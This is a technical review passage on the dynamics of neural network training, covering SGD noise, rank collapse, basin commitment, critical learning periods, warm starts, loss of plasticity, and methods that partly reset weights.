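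On another landscape, the valley was flat along its length but curved across its width. Noise pushed the weights up the sides, and the slopes there gradually moved them along the valley towards its flattest point. Noise can therefore move a network along a path of equally good solutions, but the direction depends on the valley's shape and may be unrelated to how well organised the features are. In the simulations with a barrier, the step size and the sharpness of the starting valley affected escape more than the barrier's height or the batch size.

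### One-way jumps to simpler solutions

A network that can jump from one valley to another cannot always jump back, although it can in the model with constant noise. Wang and Jacot (2023) prove this in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity and multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. The rank of the product of these matrices is the number of independent directions of the input that the network uses. With at least three weight matrices and a penalty on squared weights, the loss can have separate local minima with different ranks.

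Their task is to fill in missing entries of a table. In one experiment the known entries are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | missing |
| Row 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

A rank of 1 means one row is a multiple of the other, so the missing entry must be 4. A network can also fit the known entries with rank 2 and a small number for the missing entry. Full-batch gradient descent usually reaches a rank-2 solution when the entry in the lower left is small.

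Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can leave such a solution for one of lower rank but has zero probability of returning. For each rank r, they define a region that contains every minimum of rank r or less and none of higher rank. If the step size and penalty are small enough, SGD eventually enters the region for any r of at least 1, wherever it starts, and can never leave.

The jump down happens when SGD draws an unlucky sequence of samples. If it draws entries from only one column for a long time, the penalty keeps shrinking the final-layer weights that serve the other column, and nothing restores them.

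Whether a weakened direction can recover depends on the number of layers. Suppose each of L layers multiplies a direction by s, and let h be how strongly the data favour a larger output in that direction. The gradient increases each s at a rate hsᴸ⁻¹, while the penalty reduces it at a rate 2λs. With three layers, the penalty's effect is larger whenever s is below 2λ/h. If λ is 0.1 and h is 1, a direction whose s falls below 0.2 will keep shrinking towards zero. With two layers, both rates are proportional to s, so a weak direction can still grow back if h is above 2λ.

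In the experiment with the table above, a three-layer network trained with large steps and a strong penalty dropped to rank 1 at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot copied the network at various times and trained the copies further with small steps and a weak penalty, which let the copies fit the data closely. Copies made before the drop filled the gap in the table incorrectly, while those made afterwards filled it correctly.

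This is a modest example of rebuilding. Both kinds of copy can fit the known entries, but the later ones use a single rule that also predicts the missing entry. The process resembles Do and colleagues' pruning and retraining, except that noise and the penalty do the pruning. It also has a similar drawback, because the settings that made the jump possible kept the network from fitting its data well until Wang and Jacot reduced them.

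According to the proof, SGD will eventually drop to rank 1 if it runs for long enough, even if the data need rank 2. However, the paper acknowledges that the average wait can be "absurdly large". For this table and these settings, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a jump is roughly one half to the power 50, ignoring constants and logarithms, though the observed jump came far sooner than that bound suggests. When Wang and Jacot made the lower-left entry 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

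### Units that die or become identical

Something similar happens to individual units in nonlinear networks. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study invariant sets, which are sets of weights that SGD can't leave once it has entered them, whatever the step size or minibatches. Two kinds occur in almost every network:

- **Dead units.** If a unit's input weights, offset and output weight are all zero, and its activation function gives zero for an input of zero, every gradient for those weights is zero.
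- **Identical units.** If two units in the same layer have the same input weights, offsets and output weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical.

The spare unit described earlier was not dead in this sense, because its input weights were not zero.

Random weights never start exactly in one of these sets, but noise can draw them in because it gets weaker as they get closer. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves 75 per cent of the weight, and ten of each leave less than 6 per cent.

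This attraction can overcome a slope that points the other way. Chen and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. They add noise of strength ζθ, which vanishes at zero. If ζ² is greater than 2μ, the weight ends up at zero, even though the loss is higher there than anywhere nearby. Noise can therefore remove a unit even when keeping it would lower the loss. An earlier paper, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), found the same kind of failure, as well as landscapes where escape can be arbitrarily slow however one tunes SGD.

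Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After long training, some layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical input and output weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct units. Networks that spent longer at a large step size also had fewer, and they reached higher test accuracy once the step size was reduced. Smaller minibatches should have a similar effect according to the theory, but the number of distinct units did not vary so simply with batch size.

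These networks could still leave the invariant sets because they were near them rather than exactly inside them. Lowering the step size weakens the noise, so a set that used to attract the weights can start to repel them. The difference between two nearly identical units then grows by a roughly constant factor per step. A difference of one in a million therefore takes about twice as long to become substantial as a difference of one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues suggest that this delay helps generalisation because the network has time to relearn the strongest patterns in the data but not the weaker ones, which are often just noise.

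Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, argue that networks with nested symmetries simplify suddenly, as whole blocks of units merge. In a network shaped like a branching tree, swapping whole branches or single units leaves the output unchanged, so two branches can merge in a single event. They built a tree and a flat layer from the same 32 units and trained both using SGD with weight decay. The tree's units merged into a single group in 47 per cent of runs, sometimes when two groups of 16 joined at once. The flat layer's units mostly joined one at a time and stopped at two groups.

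Their theory predicts a cascade of merges at times that form a geometric series. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, they found three bursts of simplification, at 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000 passes through the data, just before the network generalised. Each time is about 2.1 times the one before. But three bursts are only weak evidence of a pattern, and the researchers measured the effective rank of the weights rather than following individual units. They also don't claim that the cascade alone caused the network to generalise.

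Another of their experiments shows that merging isn't always permanent. They trained six units with noisy labels until some merged, then changed the task at step 3,000, and the merged units separated again. The units could separate because they had never become exactly identical and the new task favoured distinct units strongly enough to overcome the noise.

### How far the results for linear networks carry over

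Wang and Jacot's result that the probability of return is zero assumes a linear network, small steps, a fixed penalty and a fixed task. The proof that a jump down will eventually happen also assumes that SGD draws each example independently. In practice, training usually goes through the whole dataset in random order before repeating any example, so the necessary run of similar examples may never occur. Wang and Jacot expect their result to extend to other losses and to classification, but they haven't proved it for nonlinear networks.

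Part of their argument should also apply to nonlinear networks, where a signal that passes through several weak layers will be faint too. But many modern networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The signal can bypass weak layers through these connections, so a weak feature may be able to recover. Chen and colleagues' invariant sets also exist in nonlinear networks, although residual connections make the conditions for them stricter. Their proof that noise attracts the weights to these sets is for a continuous approximation to SGD, and they tested the effect on image classifiers rather than language models.

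Rank is also a poor measure of the features in a nonlinear network, because a layer can compute many features from a few directions of its input. In a linear network, removing a direction simplifies the whole computation, and the table experiment only required that removal before the remaining weights adjusted. But in the fractured skull network, the units for the left and right sides of the face respond to different parts of the image, so they aren't near-duplicates that noise could merge. To replace them with one symmetric feature, the network must first build that feature, and the gradient has to move the weights towards it.

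## How early does a network commit to a solution, and how long does the commitment last?

Two copies of a network with the same starting weights can end up in different basins just because they see the training examples in a different order. Copies made later in training usually end up in the same basin. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this difference to measure when a network commits to a basin, meaning that the remaining randomness in training no longer affects which basin it reaches.

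### Copying a partly trained network

They call their procedure instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

Repeating this for different values of k shows when the barrier disappears. Frankle and colleagues measured it in classification error instead of loss, at 30 points along the line, and counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

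Data order matters because each step changes the point at which the network computes its next gradient. Let two minibatches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the current weights. To a good approximation for small steps, training on A before B instead of B before A shifts the weights by

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose a single weight θ starts at 0, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)² on A and (θ + 1)² on B. With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B moves θ to −0.12, while training on B and then A moves it to −0.08. This small difference hardly matters within a single valley, but near a ridge between two valleys it can determine which one the network enters.

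The table shows when the barrier vanished for five image classifiers. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

| Network | Data | When the barrier vanished | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
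| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

When copies of any network except LeNet separated at the start, the line between them passed through networks that did no better than guessing. The ImageNet figures are for errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 committed later, and Inception-v3 did not commit at any point that Frankle and colleagues tested.

Copies that separate later also have fewer steps to drift apart, which might explain the result. To check this, the researchers gave every pair of CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after separation, however late they separated, and restarted the schedule of step sizes. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so even a full run with large early steps didn't send the copies to different basins. However, instability analysis compares the copies only with each other, so both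 could have moved far from the network they came from.

Training is extremely sensitive to small changes in its earliest steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same minibatches and slightly changed the weights of one copy at different points in training. At the start, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the copies. After only 0.5 per cent of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only when the changes were about a tenth as large as the network's random starting weights. Reordering the units to match the two copies didn't lower the barriers, though a better matching method might.

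There is no exact moment of commitment. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, added a tiny disturbance and found a turning point at around step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20. Frankle and colleagues had found the opposite order, with VGG-16 committing first. The measured time of commitment therefore seems to depend on the size and kind of disturbance, and on the threshold below which a barrier counts as zero.

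### The same start with different data

Training two copies on different examples can also separate them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) split a dataset into two halves with the same mix of labels and trained one copy on each. They ordered the images so that both copies saw the same labels at the same time. With minibatches of 32 images, deep networks still ended up with a barrier between the two copies, but networks with one hidden layer did not.

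Larger minibatches or smaller steps brought the copies back into one basin. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with a standard estimate of the strength of minibatch noise,

η(N/B − 1)

where N is the number of training examples and B is the minibatch size. For half of CIFAR-10, N is 25,000. With a step size of 0.001, raising B from 32 to 512 reduces the estimate from 0.78 to 0.05. They treat the difference between the two halves as another source of noise, which averages out in the same way. When they also gave the halves different proportions of each label, residual networks separated even under conditions that had otherwise kept them together.

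In their CIFAR-10 experiments, some networks with three hidden layers had no barrier in test loss, yet averaging their weights lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which raises the test loss of the original networks and can hide a barrier that would show up in the training loss.

### What a shared basin says about features

Networks in the same basin can have different features, as Ito and colleagues' very wide networks illustrated. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined pairs of networks with no barrier between them. In nearly every layer, the network halfway along the line had activity close to a scaled average of the activity in the two original networks:

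f(½θA + ½θB) ∝ ½f(θA) + ½f(θB)

The activity of the two original networks differed. A shared basin therefore suggests that two sets of features are compatible enough to average, but doesn't mean they are identical. The relation also held for separately trained networks after their units were reordered. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that copies with no barrier between them still differed on a version of CKA.

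Much of the variation between training runs may also arise after commitment. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that two networks that differed only in their data order gave different answers for 10.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.7 per cent for networks with different starting weights. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let the order vary, the final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the order differed from the start. By Frankle and colleagues' measure, a network similar to their 14-layer ResNet had committed well before the 50th pass.

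The features also keep changing as the network learns. In 2025 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the tangent kernel continued to change after the turning point, but its distance from any later reference point soon stopped growing. They describe this as movement within a narrow cone. To test whether the movement mattered, they switched networks to lazy training at different times. Networks that switched later reached higher test accuracy, even among those that switched after step 2,000. This counts against the idea that a network merely recombines fixed features once it has committed to a basin.

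### Data order and the first frequencies

Modular addition is useful for studying what a network commits to because its solution has recognisable parts. Networks often solve it by representing numbers as waves. A frequency of 101, for example, means a wave repeats 101 times over the full range of numbers. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 9,973 using only 0.3 per cent of the possible pairs. Each comparison used the same starting weights and training pairs, and varied only the order of the pairs.

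One network saw the training pairs in the same order on every pass, with the first number mostly rising by 99 from one pair to the next. It reached 99.5 per cent test accuracy after 487 passes. Another network, trained on a random order that was also repeated on every pass, reached the same accuracy after 659. A third network got a new random order on each pass, which is standard practice, and had only 0.30 per cent test accuracy after 5,000 passes. A fourth, trained on pairs sorted by their answers, stayed at chance.

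In the first network, frequency 101 was already the strongest by the third pass. The number 101 is the size of the number range divided by the jump, 9,973/99, rounded to the nearest whole number. The same frequency became the strongest in all six runs with this ordering, although each run had different starting weights and training pairs. The data order therefore determined which feature appeared first. One of the six networks failed to generalise fully because it didn't add enough other frequencies.

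LeDoux argues that data order selects a basin while a feature is forming and has less influence afterwards. But the order repeated throughout each successful run, so it never stopped influencing training. A better test would switch to fresh random orders after the third pass and check whether frequency 101 remained the strongest. An early lead can also be temporary. In the network with the repeated random order, frequency 2,205 was the strongest by the seventh pass, but frequency 3,234 had overtaken it by the end.

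These effects may be unusually large because there were so few training pairs. In an earlier experiment with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of the possible pairs, the network with fresh random orders also generalised, and the repeated orders were only about 20 per cent faster.

### Different histories followed by identical training

Early training might leave differences between networks that persist after identical later training, which is known as history dependence. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with pairs of small convolutional networks that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten passes and then 5 to 9 for ten more. The other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same minibatches in the same order. Mutlu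 reset the optimiser's momentum before this shared phase, so only the weights could carry over the effects of earlier training.

The networks had two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer. Mutlu measured the difference between their representations as

1 − ½(CKA of the second convolutional layer + CKA of the hidden layer)

which is zero when both layers match perfectly. A pair counted as matched in accuracy at the first checkpoint where both networks scored at least 97 per cent and the gap between them was at most 0.2 percentage points.

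| Experiment | Pairs | Shared updates | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digit groups, when accuracy matched | 16 of 20 | Up to 10,000 | 0.139 |
| Reversed digit groups, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 |
| Longer shared training | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits, when accuracy matched | 5 of 5 | Up to 10,000 | 0.162 |

The 16 matched pairs still gave different answers for about 3.1 per cent of test images. The longer experiment ran for 50,000 updates, or 128 passes through the shared data. The mean difference between representations rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end, while the accuracy gap averaged only 0.18 percentage points. With five pairs, the evidence for a real increase is weak (p = 0.06), and Mutlu claims only that the difference didn't fade.

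The rotated-digit experiment tested whether the effect came from learning separate groups of labels. One task used upright digits and the other the same ten digits rotated 90 degrees. The effect persisted, so it does not require separate labels.

Mutlu then froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on the hidden layer's activity. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers' performance differed by an average of only 0.09 percentage points depending on which digits the network had learned first. With 50 examples, classifiers did 0.58 points better on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. Both kinds of network therefore contained nearly the same information about the digits, but when examples were scarce, it was slightly easier to extract from those that had learned 0 to 4 first.

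Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU reduced the difference. Unlike a ReLU unit, a LeakyReLU unit still receives some gradient when its total input is negative. Mutlu used a slightly smaller step size for this comparison because some LeakyReLU networks became unstable at the original size. After 10,000 shared updates, the mean difference was about 0.13 with either function. By 50,000, it had risen to 0.155 with ReLU and fallen to 0.115 with LeakyReLU. The final difference was smaller with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the usual tests of statistical significance were inconclusive. LeakyReLU also changes training throughout the network, so inactive units may not explain the smaller difference.

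The most serious gap is that Mutlu has no baseline for noise, such as a comparison between two networks that learned the tasks in the same order but with different minibatches. Small early changes easily separate networks, so such a pair might also differ by about 0.14 after identical further training. If it did, task order would matter no more than any other early disturbance. The advantage with 50 examples favoured the same history in most pairs, which is some evidence of an effect specific to task order. But the advantage is small, and the experiment covers only one simple dataset and one small architecture.

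### Old directions of change

Later learning can also follow directions set by an earlier task. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four pretrained image networks on sequences of small tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They mixed in examples from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. After each task, they recorded the networks' features for the same set of first-task images.

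Let D be the change in these features during a task, with a row for each image and the average change subtracted. The researchers found the main directions of change during the second task and stored them as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix U. They kept between 8 and 24 directions, depending on the network and dataset. The share of any later change that lies along these directions is

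‖DU‖² / ‖D‖²

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of training history by copying a network after its first task and teaching the two copies different second tasks. They then trained both copies on identical examples. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, each copy's later changes lay more along the directions associated with its own second task than along those for the other copy's.

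This result avoids the main weakness of Mutlu's experiment. The directions came from separate training runs on the same second tasks, so random differences between two particular copies can't easily explain the preference. The preference seems to depend on what the network learned from the second task.

Individual training steps showed a similar pattern, with features moving more along the early directions than along comparable random ones in 859 of 864 steps sampled from the final task. But when the researchers made small random changes to the weights, the features' main responses aligned less with the early directions after the final task than after the second task. Training therefore seems to favour these directions even as the network becomes more responsive in others.

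The early directions also helped the networks learn. When the researchers adjusted the penalties to remove similar amounts of movement, penalising movement along the early directions lowered accuracy on a new task by 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points more than penalising movement along random directions, averaged over the task's five training passes. With equal penalty settings, the gap was 0.4 to 8.3 points, and the uncertainty range included zero in three of the eight cases.

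However, repeated movement along the same directions can replace old features as well as preserve them. The networks had also learned general visual features in pretraining, so "early" here means early in a sequence of added tasks. The results therefore don't show what happens to the first features a network learns from random weights.

### Locked in, or no reason to converge?

Mutlu's networks might have kept their differences because they could not undo their early features. Or they might have reached equally good solutions, so that becoming more alike would not have reduced their loss.

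The linear model with two weights illustrates the second explanation. Training takes it from (3, 0) to (3.4, 0.8), but would take it from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Both solutions fit perfectly and no barrier separates them, yet the two runs stay at different solutions under identical further training unless something like weight decay favours one.

Mutlu's shared phase resembles the case without decay, because it used no weight decay and 128 passes through an easy dataset probably left little training error to drive further change. Lack of pressure to change therefore seems a more likely explanation for these networks than locked-in early features, though the experiment doesn't rule out the latter. Repeating the shared phase with weight decay would help distinguish the two. If the representations converged, lack of pressure would explain much of the persistence. If they stayed apart even when one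 solution had a clearly lower total loss, that would be better evidence that early features were locked in.

A language-model experiment comes closer to showing that training history can do harm. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports on preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that a judge prefers. A setting called β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its original behaviour. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had a mean logic score of 0.29. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. Lowering β did not restore the lost ability, but these models also had twice as much training. A comparison with 400 steps at 0.01 would show how much of the loss came from the earlier setting.

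Some networks do get stuck in clearly worse states. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked 4,084 training runs on a small synthetic task. In 1,106 of them, the activity of at least one layer collapsed to essentially a single direction of variation and never recovered. Fewer than 1 per cent of these runs reached a low training loss, so equally good solutions can't explain why they stayed collapsed. But most had already collapsed at the first recorded pass, which suggests that the cause was a poor starting state rather than a useful feature that the network later failed to replace. In another 187 runs, activity nearly collapsed in the same way but then spread out again, and 83 per cent of those runs reached a low loss.

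## Can a network recover from a bad start?

Mutlu's networks ended up different but about equally accurate. Two well-known experiments seemed to show that early training can leave a network permanently worse than a fresh one, which would be a more serious problem. A 2025 replication suggests that much of this damage lasted because later training steps were too small to undo it.

### Blurred images and partial data

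Cataracts in infancy can permanently damage a child's eyesight, even after surgeons remove them. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. They trained a network on these blurred images for some number of passes, then on the original images for 160 more. They trained a control network for 160 passes only on the original images.

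If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher than the control's, up to three times as high. In another experiment, the images were blurred for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began at around pass 30 and little or none when it began late. The early, sensitive stretch is called a critical period.

Other kinds of damage had less effect. Networks first trained on upside-down images, or with the class labels swapped, soon caught up with the control. Training on pure noise did less harm than training on blurred images, although noise contains no information about the pictures. This suggests that features learned from the blurred images interfered with later learning, since lost training time alone would have made noise at least as harmful.

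Achille and colleagues also used the Fisher information to estimate how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. Networks trained on clean images depended mostly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred images depended more on the upper ones. If the blur ended early, dependence partly shifted back towards the middle layers. If it lasted 100 passes, the middle layers remained underdeveloped, and they concluded that the network was trapped.

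Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a similar problem with undamaged images. They trained one network on half the data until it converged, then on all of it (a warm start), and another on all the data from the beginning. Residual networks fitted the training images equally well either way, but the warm-started ones were usually less accurate on new images.

| Model, optimiser and data | Accuracy from a fresh start | Accuracy from a warm start |
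|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression lost little accuracy, presumably because its loss has no separate local minima in which to get stuck. For a residual network, even a few initial passes over half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Penalising large weights helped, but networks trained from scratch with the same penalties still did better.

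These comparisons used a step size of 0.001. When Ash and Adams varied the step size and batch size, some warm-started networks matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. The networks that generalised well ended up with weights that had little correlation with their starting weights, so they seem to have recovered by losing most of what they learned in the first round.

### Restoring the step size

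Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger steps would repair both kinds of damage. He trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a step size that started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent after every pass. After 100 passes on blurred images, the step size was

0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0048

The control began its clean training with a step size of 0.1. The damaged network had the same number of passes on clean images, but its step size in each pass was about 21 times smaller than the control's in the corresponding pass.

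Pawlak first reproduced both effects. For the warm start, he trained on only 1,000 images before switching to the full training set. He then repeated the experiments with a learning-rate restart, returning the step size to 0.1 when the data changed. This removed the warm-start gap and most of the blur gap, and larger restarts worked better. Setting the step size to 0.001 after 20 or 40 passes widened the gap, because the ordinary schedule would still have been higher, at about 0.054 or 0.030.

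The larger steps may help because they make sharp valleys unstable. Raising the step size from 0.0048 to 0.1 lowers the highest curvature at which training is stable from about 420 to 20.

Achille and colleagues rejected the falling step size as an explanation because they also saw a critical period with a constant step size. But their constant values were 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for handwritten digits, while their main experiment started at 0.05. These runs show that the decay isn't necessary for the effect, but they don't rule out small steps as the cause. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with Adam at 0.001, a normal setting for that optimiser. Pawlak used only SGD, so it is unclear whether a restart would help with Adam.

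Small steps might also explain two of the other findings. When the steps are tiny, late blur barely changes the network, so it can't do much harm. By pass 100, the step size in the main experiment had fallen to about 0.0024, which could be why the balance between layers hardly changed afterwards.

Pawlak describes one exception. When he damaged the images of only some classes, the final network often confused those classes with the undamaged ones. With five of the ten classes damaged, the confusion ran in both directions, but there was none like it among the undamaged classes. He concludes that restarts work less well against this kind of damage, which is also harder to notice because overall accuracy can remain high. However, he compares networks with and without the damage and doesn't report accuracy with and without a restart, so the exception may be real but its size is unknown.

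### Does recovered accuracy mean replaced features?

Pawlak's result is strong evidence against the claim that no amount of further training can overcome a bad start. The damaged networks recovered most or all of their lost accuracy with ordinary gradient descent and no weight resets. The small gap that remained after blurring suggests that some history dependence may survive a restart, at least within the 160 passes he allowed.

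Pawlak measured only accuracy, so it is harder to say what happened to the early features. The blurred images lack fine detail, so a network that nearly matches the control has probably learned features that respond to fine detail. But it may have added these features without replacing the coarse ones, which would not be rebuilding.

Large steps might also erase so much that the network in effect starts again. Ash and Adams's weight correlations are some evidence for this, although weights can change a lot while features survive. If large steps do erase this much, gradient descent could replace bad features, but only by losing most of what the network had learned.

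One could test this with images that combine the coarse shape of one object with the fine texture of another. If a recovered network and a fresh one classify these images the same way, the old preference for coarse features has probably gone. Repeating Achille and colleagues' layer measurements after a restart would also show whether the middle layers had recovered.

### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

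Networks can also get worse at learning as they train on a long series of tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues studied it in a 2024 *Nature* paper. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities.

A common test trains a network on the same images repeatedly, with new random labels for each task. The labels follow no rule, so the network has to memorise them, and its training accuracy shows how well it can still learn. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, ran this test on handwritten digits with a four-layer network. Its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks.

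Dohare and colleagues point to inactive units and growing weights, and other researchers have proposed further causes:

- Dormant units: if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its incoming weights receive no gradient. The unit stays silent, and the network has less capacity for new tasks.
- Growing weights: if a layer normalises its activity, multiplying its incoming weights by c leaves its output unchanged but divides their gradient by c. Relative to the size of the weights, a plain gradient step is then c² times smaller. Doubling the weights makes each step a quarter as effective.
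- Falling rank: the layer's activity varies along fewer and fewer directions, so later layers have fewer distinct signals to combine.
- Changing curvature: the loss on new data may curve so sharply at the current weights that training becomes unstable. It may also become flat in most directions, which leaves fewer useful ways to move.

Hessian rank, weight growth and sharpness do not explain every case in which a network stops learning. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, trained small networks on 40 random-label tasks and looked for measurements that predict failure. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the Hessian kept a high rank, yet accuracy fell to about 10 per cent. With a different penalty, the rank was similar but accuracy stayed near 65 per cent. In two other networks, the weights grew by similar amounts and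 sharpness rose, but only one network lost the ability to learn.

Baveja and colleagues suggest that steps can become too large for the amount of noise. They derive a condition under which a step lowers the loss on average:

η < (2/S) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + σ²/B)

Here S is the curvature, g is the average gradient, σ² measures how much gradients vary between examples, and B is the batch size. Without noise, the limit is the usual 2/S. If σ²/B is ten times ‖g‖², the limit is one eleventh of that. The researchers built a scheduler that keeps each layer's step size below a similar limit that also accounts for unstable curvature. It maintained higher accuracy with all three training methods they tried.

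The scheduler often lowers the step size, whereas Pawlak raised it. The results may still be compatible, because Pawlak's networks had been left with very small steps, while Baveja and colleagues found that effective step sizes drifted upwards under the ordinary weight penalty. Pawlak also measured accuracy on new images, whereas Baveja and colleagues measured how well networks memorised random labels. Larger steps are therefore not a general remedy for loss of plasticity.

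### Weakening or replacing parts of the old network

Instead of changing the step size, one can alter the weights before training on new data. Ash and Adams proposed a simple method called shrink-and-perturb, which replaces every weight θ by

λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. In a ReLU network without offsets or normalisation, shrinking the weights preserves each layer's pattern of activity and the network's top answer. It only makes the network less confident. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the final scores shrink to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent of their old size.

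The loss of confidence matters because the network no longer fits the examples it had learned. In an ordinary warm start, the new examples produce much larger gradients than the old ones. After shrinking, both produce substantial gradients, so training improves the network on all the data.

Ash and Adams tested this by adding CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and training to convergence after each addition. With the weights shrunk (λ = 0.6) and a little noise added, the network was as accurate at every stage as one retrained from scratch, and it trained much faster. Neither adding a lot of noise without shrinking nor shrinking only the last layer fully closed the accuracy gap. The faster training suggests that the old weights were still useful and that a network can recover without losing everything it has learned.

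In 2024, Baekrok Shin and colleagues proposed a more selective version called direction-aware shrinking, or DASH. How much it shrinks the weights depends on how closely their direction matches that of the loss gradient. This is meant to preserve weights that encode useful features and suppress those that encode memorised noise.

Other methods replace individual units. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation gives each unit a score, a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It regularly resets the units with the lowest scores, but does not reset them again until they have had time to learn. At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, a layer of 1,000 units would replace about one unit every ten steps.

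Replacing an idle unit gives a network the spare unit it needs to build a new feature beside an old one. But the score measures how much a unit contributes, not how well organised its feature is. In a fractured network, the units that handle the two halves of a face separately would have high scores, so this method would not replace them.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change that makes a layer easy to train again. They replace a weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. When the columns of W are linearly independent, this is

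W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

A weight matrix usually stretches some directions of its input more than others. FIRE keeps the directions the layer had learned but sets all the stretching factors to 1, then rescales the whole layer. If the old matrix stretched one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, the new one stretches both by the same amount. This discards what the layer had learned about the directions' relative importance.

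The exact formula takes a lot of computation, so Han and colleagues approximate it by repeated multiplication. In one version, each round changes a stretching factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

The methods differ greatly in how much of the old network they destroy.

| Method | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Every weight | Nothing |
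| DASH | Shrinks weights by different amounts | Mainly the weights it identifies as useful |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Shrinks every weight and adds noise | Similar features at lower strength, if the noise is small |
| FIRE | Equalises the stretching factors of each matrix it treats | The directions, without their relative strengths |
| Replacing idle units | Units that contribute little | Nearly everything the network was using |

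The settings matter too. In Han and colleagues' warm-start tests on images, the best version of shrink-and-perturb kept only 20 per cent of each trained weight and took the rest from its initial value. Of the three methods they compared for how far they moved the weights, FIRE moved them least and DASH most. When they added training data in ten stages, accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset or use of DASH, but hardly at all after FIRE.

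Preserving more of the network did not always give better results. Methods that replace idle units did poorly in these image tests. The three warm-start tasks began with 10 per cent of the data. FIRE was the most accurate method on two of them, but DASH did better on a small vision transformer.

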